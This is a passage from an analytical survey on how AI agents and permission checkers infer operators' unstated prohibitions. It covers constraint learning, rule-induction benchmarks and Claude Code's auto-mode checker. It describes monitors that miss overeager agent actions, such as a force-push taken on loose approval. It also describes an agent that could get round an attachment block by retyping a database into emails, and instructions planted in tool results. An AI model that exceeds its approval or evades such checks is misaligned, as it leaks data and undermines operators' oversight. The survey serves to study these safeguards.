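The numerator is the same for every rule that allows all the demonstrations, so the best of these rules is the one with the smallest Z(h). Let m(h) be the probability that a person with no rule to obey would do something h forbids. Then Z(h) is smallest when m(h) is largest, and the problem becomes

maximise m(h), subject to h allowing every demonstration

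If a person who knew of no rules would break a candidate rule h in a fraction m(h) of jobs, then N demonstrations that never break it are (1/(1 − m(h)))^N times as likely under h as under no rule. Suppose an assistant who knows the company's rules does 200 jobs and never exports customer data, while a person who knew of no rules would have exported it in 5% of them. The odds in favour of a rule against exporting it rise by a factor of 1/0.95²⁰⁰, or about 28,500. For an action that such a person would take in only one job in 10,000, the odds rise by just 2%.

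Allowed examples reverse the size principle. They favour the largest rule that avoids them, whereas blocked examples favour the smallest rule that contains them. If every conceivable rule is a candidate, the largest one forbids everything nobody has demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the rule from small pieces, each of which forbids one situation, action or feature. They repeatedly add the piece that covers the most remaining probability, and stop when another piece would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. At each step, the chosen pieces cover at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same number of pieces could cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that subtracts a penalty for the size of the rule.

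Scobee and Sastry first tested the method in a simulated grid. With 100 demonstrations, it found the constraints that affected the route but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, many of the constraints it added were false. They also tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It located the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three that were clear.

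Failing to detect whether unattractive actions are forbidden matters more when a machine learns from a person's record. No human assistant would retype a customer database into 3,000 separate emails, so the assistant's record doesn't show whether the operator forbids it. For an agent, retyping the database might be an easy way around a block on attachments.

More recent methods often alternate between two steps. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes one that trains a learner to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, then trains a classifier to tell the learner's situations from the expert's. If J(π, c) is the total that a policy π accumulates on a constraint function c, the next constraint is

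ĉ = argmax over c of [J(learner, c) − J(expert, c)]

The function scores highest where the learner goes and the expert does not, but it may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), such methods find the larger set of situations from which breaking the rule has become unavoidable. A driver who must not hit a tree, for example, also stays out of every position from which it is too late to brake or turn. Similarly, suppose an office system automatically publishes anything saved to a certain folder after one minute. A learner that never sees a customer file saved there may conclude that saving it there is forbidden, when the operator objects only to publication. That conclusion is harmless until the company switches off automatic publishing, when it starts to cause over-blocking.

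Work from 2026 includes *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which extends constraint inference to several objectives. For office work, a known reward is probably the harder requirement to meet. The value of a shorter route across a grid is easy to specify, but it is hard to say how much a competent assistant gains by emailing a spreadsheet instead of summarising it.

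### Policies built from normal runs

A simpler approach uses no rewards and allows only normal behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and turns them into a policy. The policy rejects whatever doesn't match the record, which makes this a form of residual prohibition.

AgentGuardian converts each call into 150 numbers that reflect the tool, its input, the agent's stated reasoning, the result, and quantities such as the time of day. It groups similar calls and writes a rule for each group. The rule consists of permitted ranges for the quantities and text patterns for the inputs, which a language model merges into a compact set. AgentGuardian also builds a graph that links one tool to another only if a recorded run used the second right after the first. A new call must match a rule and follow a path in the graph.

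Abaev and colleagues tested this on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, they built the policy from 60 harmless runs, then tested it on 40 more harmless runs and 10 runs with invalid or malicious requests. Across both agents, the policies missed 2 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless runs, or 10% in each case. With only 20 bad requests, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Some of the bad requests were also rather easy to spot, such as one with two @ signs in an email address. Half of the wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, which have little to do with what an operator means to forbid.

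The policies became narrower as the number of recorded runs grew. Policies from only 10 runs had patterns so general that they matched almost any input. A closure learner would instead start with a narrow permitted set and widen it with each new example. A language model that writes a pattern from a handful of file names may write one that matches any text, which permits far more than anyone demonstrated.

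One of the published patterns seems to have this fault even though it is based on more runs. Abaev and colleagues describe it as limiting a research agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI. As printed, the pattern has three alternatives, and the third matches any string without spaces. It would therefore also let the agent read a customer list saved as a text file in another folder.

### Predicting one person's answers

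Michael and Roesner note that the only alternative commercial agents tend to offer to constant permission requests is letting an AI system decide. Such a system could at least learn from the person's earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about queries such as booking a flight. For each kind of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

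Wu and colleagues then combined two methods to predict the answers. They gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, each person's past decisions, age group, education, and attitudes to privacy and AI. A second program, of the kind used to recommend films, predicted answers from the choices of people with similar histories. They added its most confident predictions to the language model's instructions.

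In the table, a miss is a request that the model granted and the person would have refused.

| Past queries available | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 (the full record) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test data, 5,244 were to share. Approving everything would therefore be right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model without any history, but would have a miss rate of 100%. Giving the model one to four past queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, mainly because it refused fewer things the person would have allowed. It improved more slowly at recognising what the person would refuse, and missed refusals are what worry an operator trying to prevent leaks. One to four queries also provided more than one to four examples, since the test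 data contained about 42 decisions per person from at most 20 queries, an average of at least two per query.

Wu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. The person would still have to decide the other 74.1%, for which the overall accuracy of 85.1% implies an accuracy of about 82%. The test excludes every answer in which the person wanted to be asked again next time, so it covers only the cases on which people were most settled. For data that the task needed, people chose "always" or "never" only about 45% of the time.

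The model's accuracy varied widely between people. It predicted every answer correctly for 12.7% of them, but was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. It also did badly on some of the most sensitive data. For example, it wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had allowed.

The recommendation method could give the office agent a prior to replace the invented one in the earlier calculations. If most companies that blocked these three exports later allowed brochures and blocked a fourth export, the agent would have an empirical reason to favour C. It would still need a way to recognise a company whose lawyers meant D.

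### Labels, rules and prompts

An operator who blocks three exports is teaching by example, which isn't always the best way to explain a preference. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared teaching by example with writing keyword rules and writing a prompt for a language model. In the study, 37 people with no programming experience were asked to build filters for unwanted comments on YouTube videos about gun control. Each person first labelled 100 comments to serve as the answer key, then had 15 minutes with each method.

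Prompts caught the most unwanted comments, with a miss rate 20.5 percentage points lower than that of filters trained on labels and 23.2 points lower than that of rules. When they removed a comment, prompts and rules were right about equally often, and filters trained on labels were right somewhat less often. Prompting reached 95% of its best overall score within five minutes on average. After that, people made little progress, because they tended to add new categories of unwanted comments and found it harder to narrow existing ones.

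The participants found each method easiest for a different kind of preference:

- **Labels** suited people who knew an unwanted comment when they saw it but couldn't say what was wrong with it.
- **Rules** suited specific topics, such as a particular bombing that someone didn't want to read about.
- **Prompts** suited preferences that were general and already clear, such as removing calls for violence.

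C is general and clear, so these results suggest that the office operator would do better to write it down than to rely on blocked examples. Labels could also mislead the learner through a coincidence in the sample. One participant worried that if all the labelled comments happened to mention Texas, the algorithm would learn to remove comments about Texas. People often combined methods by pasting example comments into their prompts, but the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, sometimes failed to remove even those comments.

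A newer method, *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), generates the labels from the written policy. A language model writes cases close to the policy's boundary, each with a proposed label. One copy of a model argues for the label, and several others act as judges. A case joins the training data only if all the judges agree; otherwise the system revises or discards it. On four policies, a small model trained on these cases scored between 87% and 96% on human-curated test examples. The best general model that only read the policy scored between 85% and 94%, and did not beat the trained model on any of the four.

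This saves the operator the work of labelling, but the judges can only reliably label cases the policy already settles. For example, "no customer data may leave the company" doesn't settle whether a chart of total sales by region, based on customer records, may be sent outside. If the judges disagree, the case is discarded. If they agree, the label is an answer the operator never gave. In cases like this, one decision from the operator would be more useful than many generated labels.

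### Actions that passed unnoticed

All of this assumes that the operator accepted every action that went through, but the operator may never have seen some of them. How much this matters depends on why the operator missed them.

Suppose the agent starts with an even chance that brochures are forbidden, and 120 brochure mailings go through in a week. Suppose also that the operator notices each mailing with probability v and blocks any forbidden one they notice. The chance that all 120 go through is then (1 − v)¹²⁰ if brochures are forbidden and 1 if they are allowed.

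| What the operator sees | Chance that brochures are forbidden, after 120 pass |
|---|---|
| Every mailing | 0 |
| A random 5% of mailings | 0.2% |
| A random 1% of mailings | 23% |
| Either no mailings at all or a random 5%, with even odds | 33% |
| No mailings | 50% |

If the operator notices only one mailing in 20, a single pass is weak evidence and lowers the chance only from 50% to 49%. Such passes add up quickly if the operator misses mailings at random, but not if the operator may be ignoring the whole category. In the fourth row, another million mailings would leave the chance at 33%, because an operator who ignores the category would see none of them. So the objection is strongest for the kinds of action that an operator has no reason to look at.

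Even an overseer who watches every action makes mistakes. When the early Road Runner Blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues went through its 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Presumably many of the errors were dangerous actions that the overseer had let pass. Scobee and Sastry's method is even more sensitive to mistakes, since one demonstration that breaks a rule is enough to stop it from learning that rule.

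AgentGuardian relies on the assumption that nothing bad happens during the trial period. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Either would catch a single odd export, but an export that the agent makes unnoticed every morning would look like normal business. Leaving out rare inputs might also remove the monthly payment records that the company sends to its bank, and the policy would then block them.

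Explicit approval is better evidence than silence, but neither is proof. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people agreed to share data that a task didn't need about 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they thought it didn't. A model trained to reproduce their answers would also overshare.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a learner that counts which choices its environment has rewarded. With enough experience, it behaves as those rewards favour, whether or not they reflect what people would have wanted. The office agent could go wrong in the same way if it counted silence as approval. Suppose 50 exports to one outside server go unnoticed before the operator finds out and blocks the next three. A learner that starts with one imaginary allowed export and one imaginary blocked export would put the chance that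 the next export is forbidden at (3 + 1)/(53 + 2), or 7%. If it counted only the three decisions a person made, the chance would be (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

The agent should weigh each unblocked action by how likely a person was to notice it. Ignoring every unreviewed action would also discard the evidence from the brochure mailings.

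## How well language models induce rules from examples

Most of the learners described so far follow an explicit procedure, so we can calculate what they would conclude from three blocked exports. A language model has no stated rule class or prior. It receives the examples as text in its prompt, and we need experiments to find out how it generalises from them.

The model can use the examples in two ways. It can judge each new case directly, answering "allow" or "block" to a prompt that lists the three blocked exports and describes a brochure mailing. Or it can first write down a rule, such as "no customer data may leave the company", and then apply that rule to the brochure. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls these implicit and explicit inductive reasoning. One reason for an operator to prefer the explicit way is that a person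 can read and correct a written rule.

However, Lin and colleagues found that models generally did worse when they stated a rule before answering. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seven tasks from biology and chemistry. In one task, the models had to work out a genetic code (which amino acid each triplet of DNA letters stands for) from pairs of sequences, and the researchers had scrambled the real code so that memory wouldn't help. Writing five rules and taking a vote recovered some of the lost accuracy. Testing the five rules on the examples and revising the best one up to three times helped further, but Gemini still averaged 39.1%, against 43.8% when it answered directly. The other two models gained less than one percentage point over answering directly.

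### Hypothesis search

That last method is a form of hypothesis search. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, studied a larger version in September 2025, using 100 puzzles about lists of numbers. A typical puzzle turns [10, 3, 39, 93, 93, 3, 10, 39] into [93, 39, 10, 3], and the rule is to put the different numbers in order from largest to smallest. The search has five steps:

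1. The language model reads the examples and proposes a rule in words. It does this 64 times.
2. The model condenses the 64 proposals into eight distinct rules.
3. For each of the eight, it writes eight short programs that carry out the rule.
4. The system runs each program on the examples and accepts one that reproduces every output.
5. If a program fails, the model receives the error and revises the program, for up to three rounds.

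If no program passes, the system uses the one that got the most examples right. A puzzle takes at most 257 calls to the language model.

In an earlier experiment, people attempted the same 100 puzzles, predicting each new output after seeing between zero and ten examples. Hypothesis search learned the functions at about the same rate as people. GPT-4o and Codex, which wrote a program straight from the examples, did much worse. So putting the rule into words seems to help when a computer can check the result.

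Parab and colleagues also measured where the search went wrong:

| Stage | Share of trials that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A correct rule among the 64 proposals | 46.4% |
| A correct rule among the eight condensed ones | 34.5% |
| A program that reproduces all the examples | 61.2% |
| A program that is right about the new case | 62.0% |

The condensing step discarded about a quarter of the correct rules. The bigger problem was that the model often failed to propose a correct rule. When it did propose one, the odds of getting the new case right were about 17 times higher. When neither the proposals nor the condensed list contained a correct rule, the final program was still right about the new case 37% of the time. The step that writes and revises programs can therefore make up for a wrong description, but the operator would then be reading a different rule from the one the system enforces.

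The testing step would be much weaker for the office agent, because a blocked action supplies only the word "forbidden". Each example in a list puzzle supplies a whole output, and a wrong rule will usually get some of it wrong. Programs for L, C, D, F and O would all pass the test on the three exports, as would a one-line program that blocks everything. With 64 proposals, the model might well generate all five rules, but it couldn't choose between them unless it also weighed them by prior and size. An approved brochure would rule out F, O and the one-line program.

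### Right labels from wrong rules

A model can also label cases well without finding the rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman tested this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (July 2025), using an existing experiment on people. In each round, the learner sees a small set of coloured shapes, guesses which are "wudsy", and is then given the correct labels. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 combined features of a single object, as in "blue or small, but not both", and 78 compared objects with each other, as in "the only medium-sized object in its set". About 22 people had answered for each rule.

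The table gives the accuracy on the last quarter of about 75 objects, when the learner has seen most of the evidence.

| Learner | Rules about single objects | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

These models, all released by 2024, learned about as well as people, judging by the labels they gave. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models matched the pattern of human answers at least as closely as the best Bayesian models did.

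They then asked GPT-4 to state its rule as it went along. The stated rules agreed with its own labels 96% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the simpler rules and none of the 78 others. For example, when the true rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 settled on "large and blue", which fit 85% of the labels it had seen. Its labelling accuracy also fell by about five percentage points on both kinds of rule, to 93.4% on the simpler ones and 68.7% on the others. It isn't clear that people would have stated the rules better, since their descriptions in the original experiment were much less precise than their labelling.

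*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, June 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. Agents must work out from accounts of past quests which weapon or ritual defeats which kind of guardian, then act on that rule in a text game. Some hidden rules have an exception that overrides everything else, much as an operator might mean C but allow payment records to go to the bank. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule. People outscored the strongest of six models by 13% on a measure that rewards success in few attempts, and by 30% on stating the rule. Only seven people took part, so the margins are rough.

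Some models did fairly well in the game but could hardly state the rule. Zheng and colleagues traced part of this to copying. When they supplied only some of the accounts, success on one task rose and then fell as they added more, tracking the chance of winning by picking an item at random from the accounts. A permission checker that copied from its examples would handle repeats of the three blocked exports perfectly and would in effect enforce L. To detect this, the operator would have to test it on routes that don't appear in the examples.

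### When written reasoning hurts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that this made induction worse. They showed eight models short records of play from modified versions of chess, Texas Hold'em, blackjack and a dice game, and asked for the rules. Some rules were the normal ones and others were invented, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The chess records contained 10 to 12 moves, all legal, so the models, like the office agent, saw examples of only one kind.

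Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right. On one of the invented chess rules, models that don't write out their reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The same pattern appeared in the other three games.

The researchers read the failed chains of reasoning for chess and found that about half of the failures came from doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as the pieces. Another 22% to 26% came from overgeneralising from a few examples, and about 15% to 17% from rules with no basis in the record. A model also overgeneralised in blackjack, where one true rule was that a pair of different suits loses, and the model concluded that any pair loses. A permission checker that overgeneralised in this way would block actions the operator meant to allow.

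Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model of how errors accumulate. Let eₖ be the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step k. Then

eₖ = (1 − γαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ

where αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the step addresses what is still wrong, εₖ is random error in carrying it out, and γ is the weight the model gives to the step. A step with negative αₖ makes the existing error larger, and every step adds noise. They conclude that there is an ideal length of reasoning, after which further steps do harm.

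That conclusion holds only if conditions change between steps. If γ is constant and each step draws αₖ and εₖ independently from the same distributions, the average squared error at each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, so it either only falls or only rises. For it to fall and then rise, later steps must be worse than earlier ones, for example because the model keeps asking questions after it has run out of useful ones.

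The proposed fixes constrain the model's reasoning. A template makes the model list the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them. Worked examples show how to do this without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) keeps the reasoning short. Together these raised accuracy on three of the invented rules by 20% to 40% in chess and dice. Checking a proposed rule against the examples would help the office agent less, for the same reason that hypothesis search works less well there.

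The two groups of models are hard to compare because three of the four reasoning models were small, while most of the others were flagships of their time. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran the same Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning on a number puzzle. Reasoning raised the success rate from 6% to 21% for the smallest model, from 23% to 34% for the middle one and from 33% to 41% for the largest. These models could test their ideas and get feedback, whereas the game records were fixed. So written reasoning may well hurt when a model has a few one-sided examples and can't test its ideas, but the 2025 results don't show that reasoning hurts in general.

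### Testing outside the guess

The number puzzle comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which Wason told them fit the rule. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and they had mostly proposed triples that broke their own guess.

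Psychologists call a proposal a positive test if it fits the current guess and a negative test if it doesn't. Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. In 1987, Klayman and Ha pointed out that a positive test can also prove a guess wrong. Which kind of test works depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as this table shows for the office.

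| Guess compared with the operator's rule | Error | What can reveal it | Office example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | none | nothing | guess C, operator means C |
| Too narrow | under-blocking | an action outside the guess that the operator forbids | guess L, operator means C |
| Too broad | over-blocking | an action inside the guess that the operator allows | guess O, operator means C |
| Partly overlapping | both | either of these | guess D, operator means O |
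| No overlap | both | any action inside the guess, or a forbidden one outside it | impossible, since both contain the blocked examples |

If an agent guesses L and asks again about emailing the customer list, it will be told that this is forbidden and learn nothing. It has to try something outside L. If the operator means C, only 7 of the 97 kinds of action outside L would reveal the error. An agent that tried the 97 in random order would need about 12 tests on average to find one of those 7, so it should start with the most likely candidates, such as the screenshot.

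In normal use, a checker blocks every action that fits its guess about what is forbidden, so it can test that guess only on actions that don't fit it (negative tests). Unless someone reviews the blocked actions, a guess that is too broad can go uncorrected indefinitely.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) is a benchmark built around guesses that are too narrow. Each game starts with three items from a narrow category, while the hidden rule is a broader one. In one game, the items are a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates, and the rule is "animal". On each turn, the player proposes three more items along with its current guess, and learns whether all three items fit the rule. It has 20 turns and can announce an answer at any time. The hidden rule in each of the 100 games was "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" or "plant".

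Twelve models played. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 12% |

The larger reasoning models generally did best, but two small ones, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without written reasoning. Models that relied more on positive tests tended to win fewer games (rank correlation −0.779). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% for the models without written reasoning. The researchers' regression predicts that a typical model would win about 75% of games if a fifth of its tests were positive, and 20% if four-fifths were.

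A copy of the same model gave the feedback in each game and sometimes got it wrong, but this made little difference to the results. The game's design mattered more, because the starting items always came from a subcategory. The first guess was therefore nearly always too narrow, and negative tests were the right strategy most of the time. They would have been a handicap if the rules had been narrower than the obvious guess. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of positive tests was 20% in the games it won and 50% in those it lost, but this may be partly because a player that is stuck may fall back on confirming its current guess.

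Many losing players also guessed rules outside the progression from narrow to broad categories. These rules either only partly overlapped with the true one or concerned spelling, as in "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess about the words themselves in 92% of the games it lost. An office agent would do the same if it based its guess on all three blocked files having names ending in .xlsx. "Artifact" was the hardest rule, and most models won between 0% and 30% of those games. Bertolazzi and colleagues think it was hard because artifacts have so little in common. O may be hard to infer for the same reason, as it covers both customer databases and meeting confirmations.

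Jhaveri and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of tests affects success, because they used prompts to change which tests the models chose. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last test and give the next test the opposite property. Another gave the hidden rule and its complement separate names, DAX and MED, and made the model describe both. For six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and 57% with the second. For five models without written reasoning, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. Falsification doesn't fully explain success, because the Qwen3 models succeeded more often when they switched to written reasoning, even though they less often tested examples that didn't fit their guesses.

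In the office, running a negative test by taking a real action could cause a leak. The agent would have to ask the operator instead, and deciding which questions are worth asking is a separate problem.

### Scores on the newest models

Most of these results describe models that the leading ones have since overtaken. The best-known tests of induction are the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how one turns into the other and applies the change to a new grid. The third puts it in an unfamiliar game-like environment, where it has to discover how things work by acting. ARC Prize's *Results* list these scores for late 2026:

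| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the first test. Two to ten members of the public tried each task in the second test, and at least two of them solved it. The leading models are therefore about level with people on the first test and close to the ceiling on the others.

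Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the summer of 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote down the mechanics of each environment as logical rules. Writing down rules in this way is explicit induction, and it evidently works well for a strong enough model.

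A permission checker has to run on every action, so an operator may prefer a cheaper model for it. The cheaper models, in the lower rows of the table, are much worse than the others at learning an unfamiliar environment.

Some recent models still have difficulty with rules that change. In *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), Wang, Lai and colleagues tested eight models, none of which are in the table's top three rows. Each model chooses between four levels of intervention in invented cases from fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A hidden rule determines which level is best, and it changes partway through without notice. The model can also make up cases and see how each choice would turn out. On a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Sol 61.9%.

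Supplying more evidence raised the average by 9.4 percentage points, and keeping the rule fixed raised it by 6.2. The models were better at using evidence than at gathering it, and gathering more didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried 113 cases per task on average and scored 53%, while Gemini tried 88. An operator's rule can also change without the agent being told. If the company's lawyers decide next spring that no AI system may touch customer records, the operator will mean D, but the agent will still have three blocked exports that fit C.

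### What artificial rules leave out

These benchmarks mostly use rules that a model can't have learned in training, such as what makes a shape "wudsy". Real prohibitions have purposes, and language models are trained on a lot of text about privacy law, trade secrets and embarrassing leaks. This should help a model recognize that publishing a screenshot of a customer record is as bad as emailing the customer list, even though the two commands look nothing alike. But it may also lead the model to rely on general information about companies instead of on what this operator has blocked.

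*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, November 2026) tested three models with questions about grammar. The models saw sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, then answered questions such as whether numbers come before or after nouns. They seem to have answered largely from memory. They could name between 59% and 80% of the 195 languages from 16 sentences, and shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences made almost no difference to accuracy with up to 128 pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna could answer 83% of the questions from the language's name alone, and adding the sentences brought essentially no improvement.

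The models' explanations did not reveal this. With the shuffled translations, GPT-5.6 Luna quoted sentences from the material in 94% of its answers but pointed out the mismatch in only 0.2%. An agent that cites the three blocked exports as its reason for blocking a brochure may also have reached its decision some other way.

Zhang and colleagues then disguised the languages with a cipher. The examples now affected the models' answers, but the models tended to assume that the disguised language shared the translation's grammar. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, up from 15% when it saw no translations. On 24 languages that no model could recognise, the two models they tested did no better than always giving the answer most common among the world's languages.

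In the office example, this suggests that a model will do well with a typical operator but may do badly with an unusual one. If the operator cares about privacy, the model may know without being told that an encrypted backup is harmless. If the operator is protecting trade secrets and means F, the same knowledge leads the model toward C, and further blocked exports of customer data will seem to confirm C.

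An operator could check for this much as the researchers did, by changing the examples and seeing whether the model's decisions change. One copy of the model gets the three exports plus a blocked brochure, which leaves only F and O of the five rules. Another gets the three exports plus a blocked internal analysis, which leaves only D. The first copy should stop a price list from going to a client, and the second should let it through. If both make the same decision, the model is not using the fourth example.

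## How AI agents' permission checkers handle unstated limits

Several programming agents now come with a permission checker. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode, for which Anthropic reports fairly low error rates. Outside researchers have measured far higher error rates on tasks where the user never stated the limit the agent was supposed to respect.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, every action in auto mode goes through a fixed series of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

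1. If the action matches one of the user's own allow, ask or deny rules, Claude Code follows that rule, with a few exceptions.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the folder where the agent is working, it normally goes ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, which is a second language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default).

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the results of the tool calls because an attacker could plant instructions in them, and leaves out anything the agent wrote about its reasons so that the agent can't talk the checker into approving something.

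This restriction also improved the checker's decisions on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. A version that received only the tool calls missed even fewer of these actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The checker applies rules written in ordinary prose, which Anthropic arranges in four levels. Nothing overrides a hard block, and the built-in one covers leaks of sensitive data. Soft blocks cover actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a program. Listed exceptions override soft blocks, and so does a user's request if it describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too general.

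Users can also set limits during a conversation. If someone tells Claude Code "don't push", its permission checker blocks pushes until that person lifts the ban. The checker finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, not by looking up a stored rule, so the ban can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

Suppose the office agent ran in auto mode and the operator entered the three blocked exports as deny rules. Claude Code would stop those three at the first step. The checker does not receive the deny rules, so it would infer nothing from them about a fourth export. It would probably stop the fourth export anyway, because of its built-in rule on leaks. Auto mode therefore starts from something close to C, whatever the operator has blocked. An operator who means F or O has to write that rule out. One who means D needs deny rules on the customer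 files themselves, because the agent can read a file without going through the checker.

Anthropic's checker decides in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model uses the slower reasoning only on the doubtful ones.

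When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Error rates in ordinary work

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
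|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from the company's own employees. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The 17% miss rate represents only nine of those 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The second stage cuts false blocks to about a twentieth of their original number, but it releases roughly one in ten of the overeager actions.

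Even a false-block rate of 0.4% produces more wrong blocks than right ones if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Then in 1,000 actions the checker makes, on average,

correct blocks = 1 × 0.83 ≈ 0.8

false blocks = 999 × 0.004 ≈ 4

About five blocks in six are therefore mistakes, and about one action in 5,900 is a dangerous one that gets through. With the first stage alone, there would be roughly 90 false blocks for every correct one. False and correct blocks would be equally common if about one action in 210 were dangerous. False blocks do fairly little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

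In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but interpreted the user's approval too broadly. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to a program) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. ConLeash avoids this kind of guess by asking the user how far an approval should extend.

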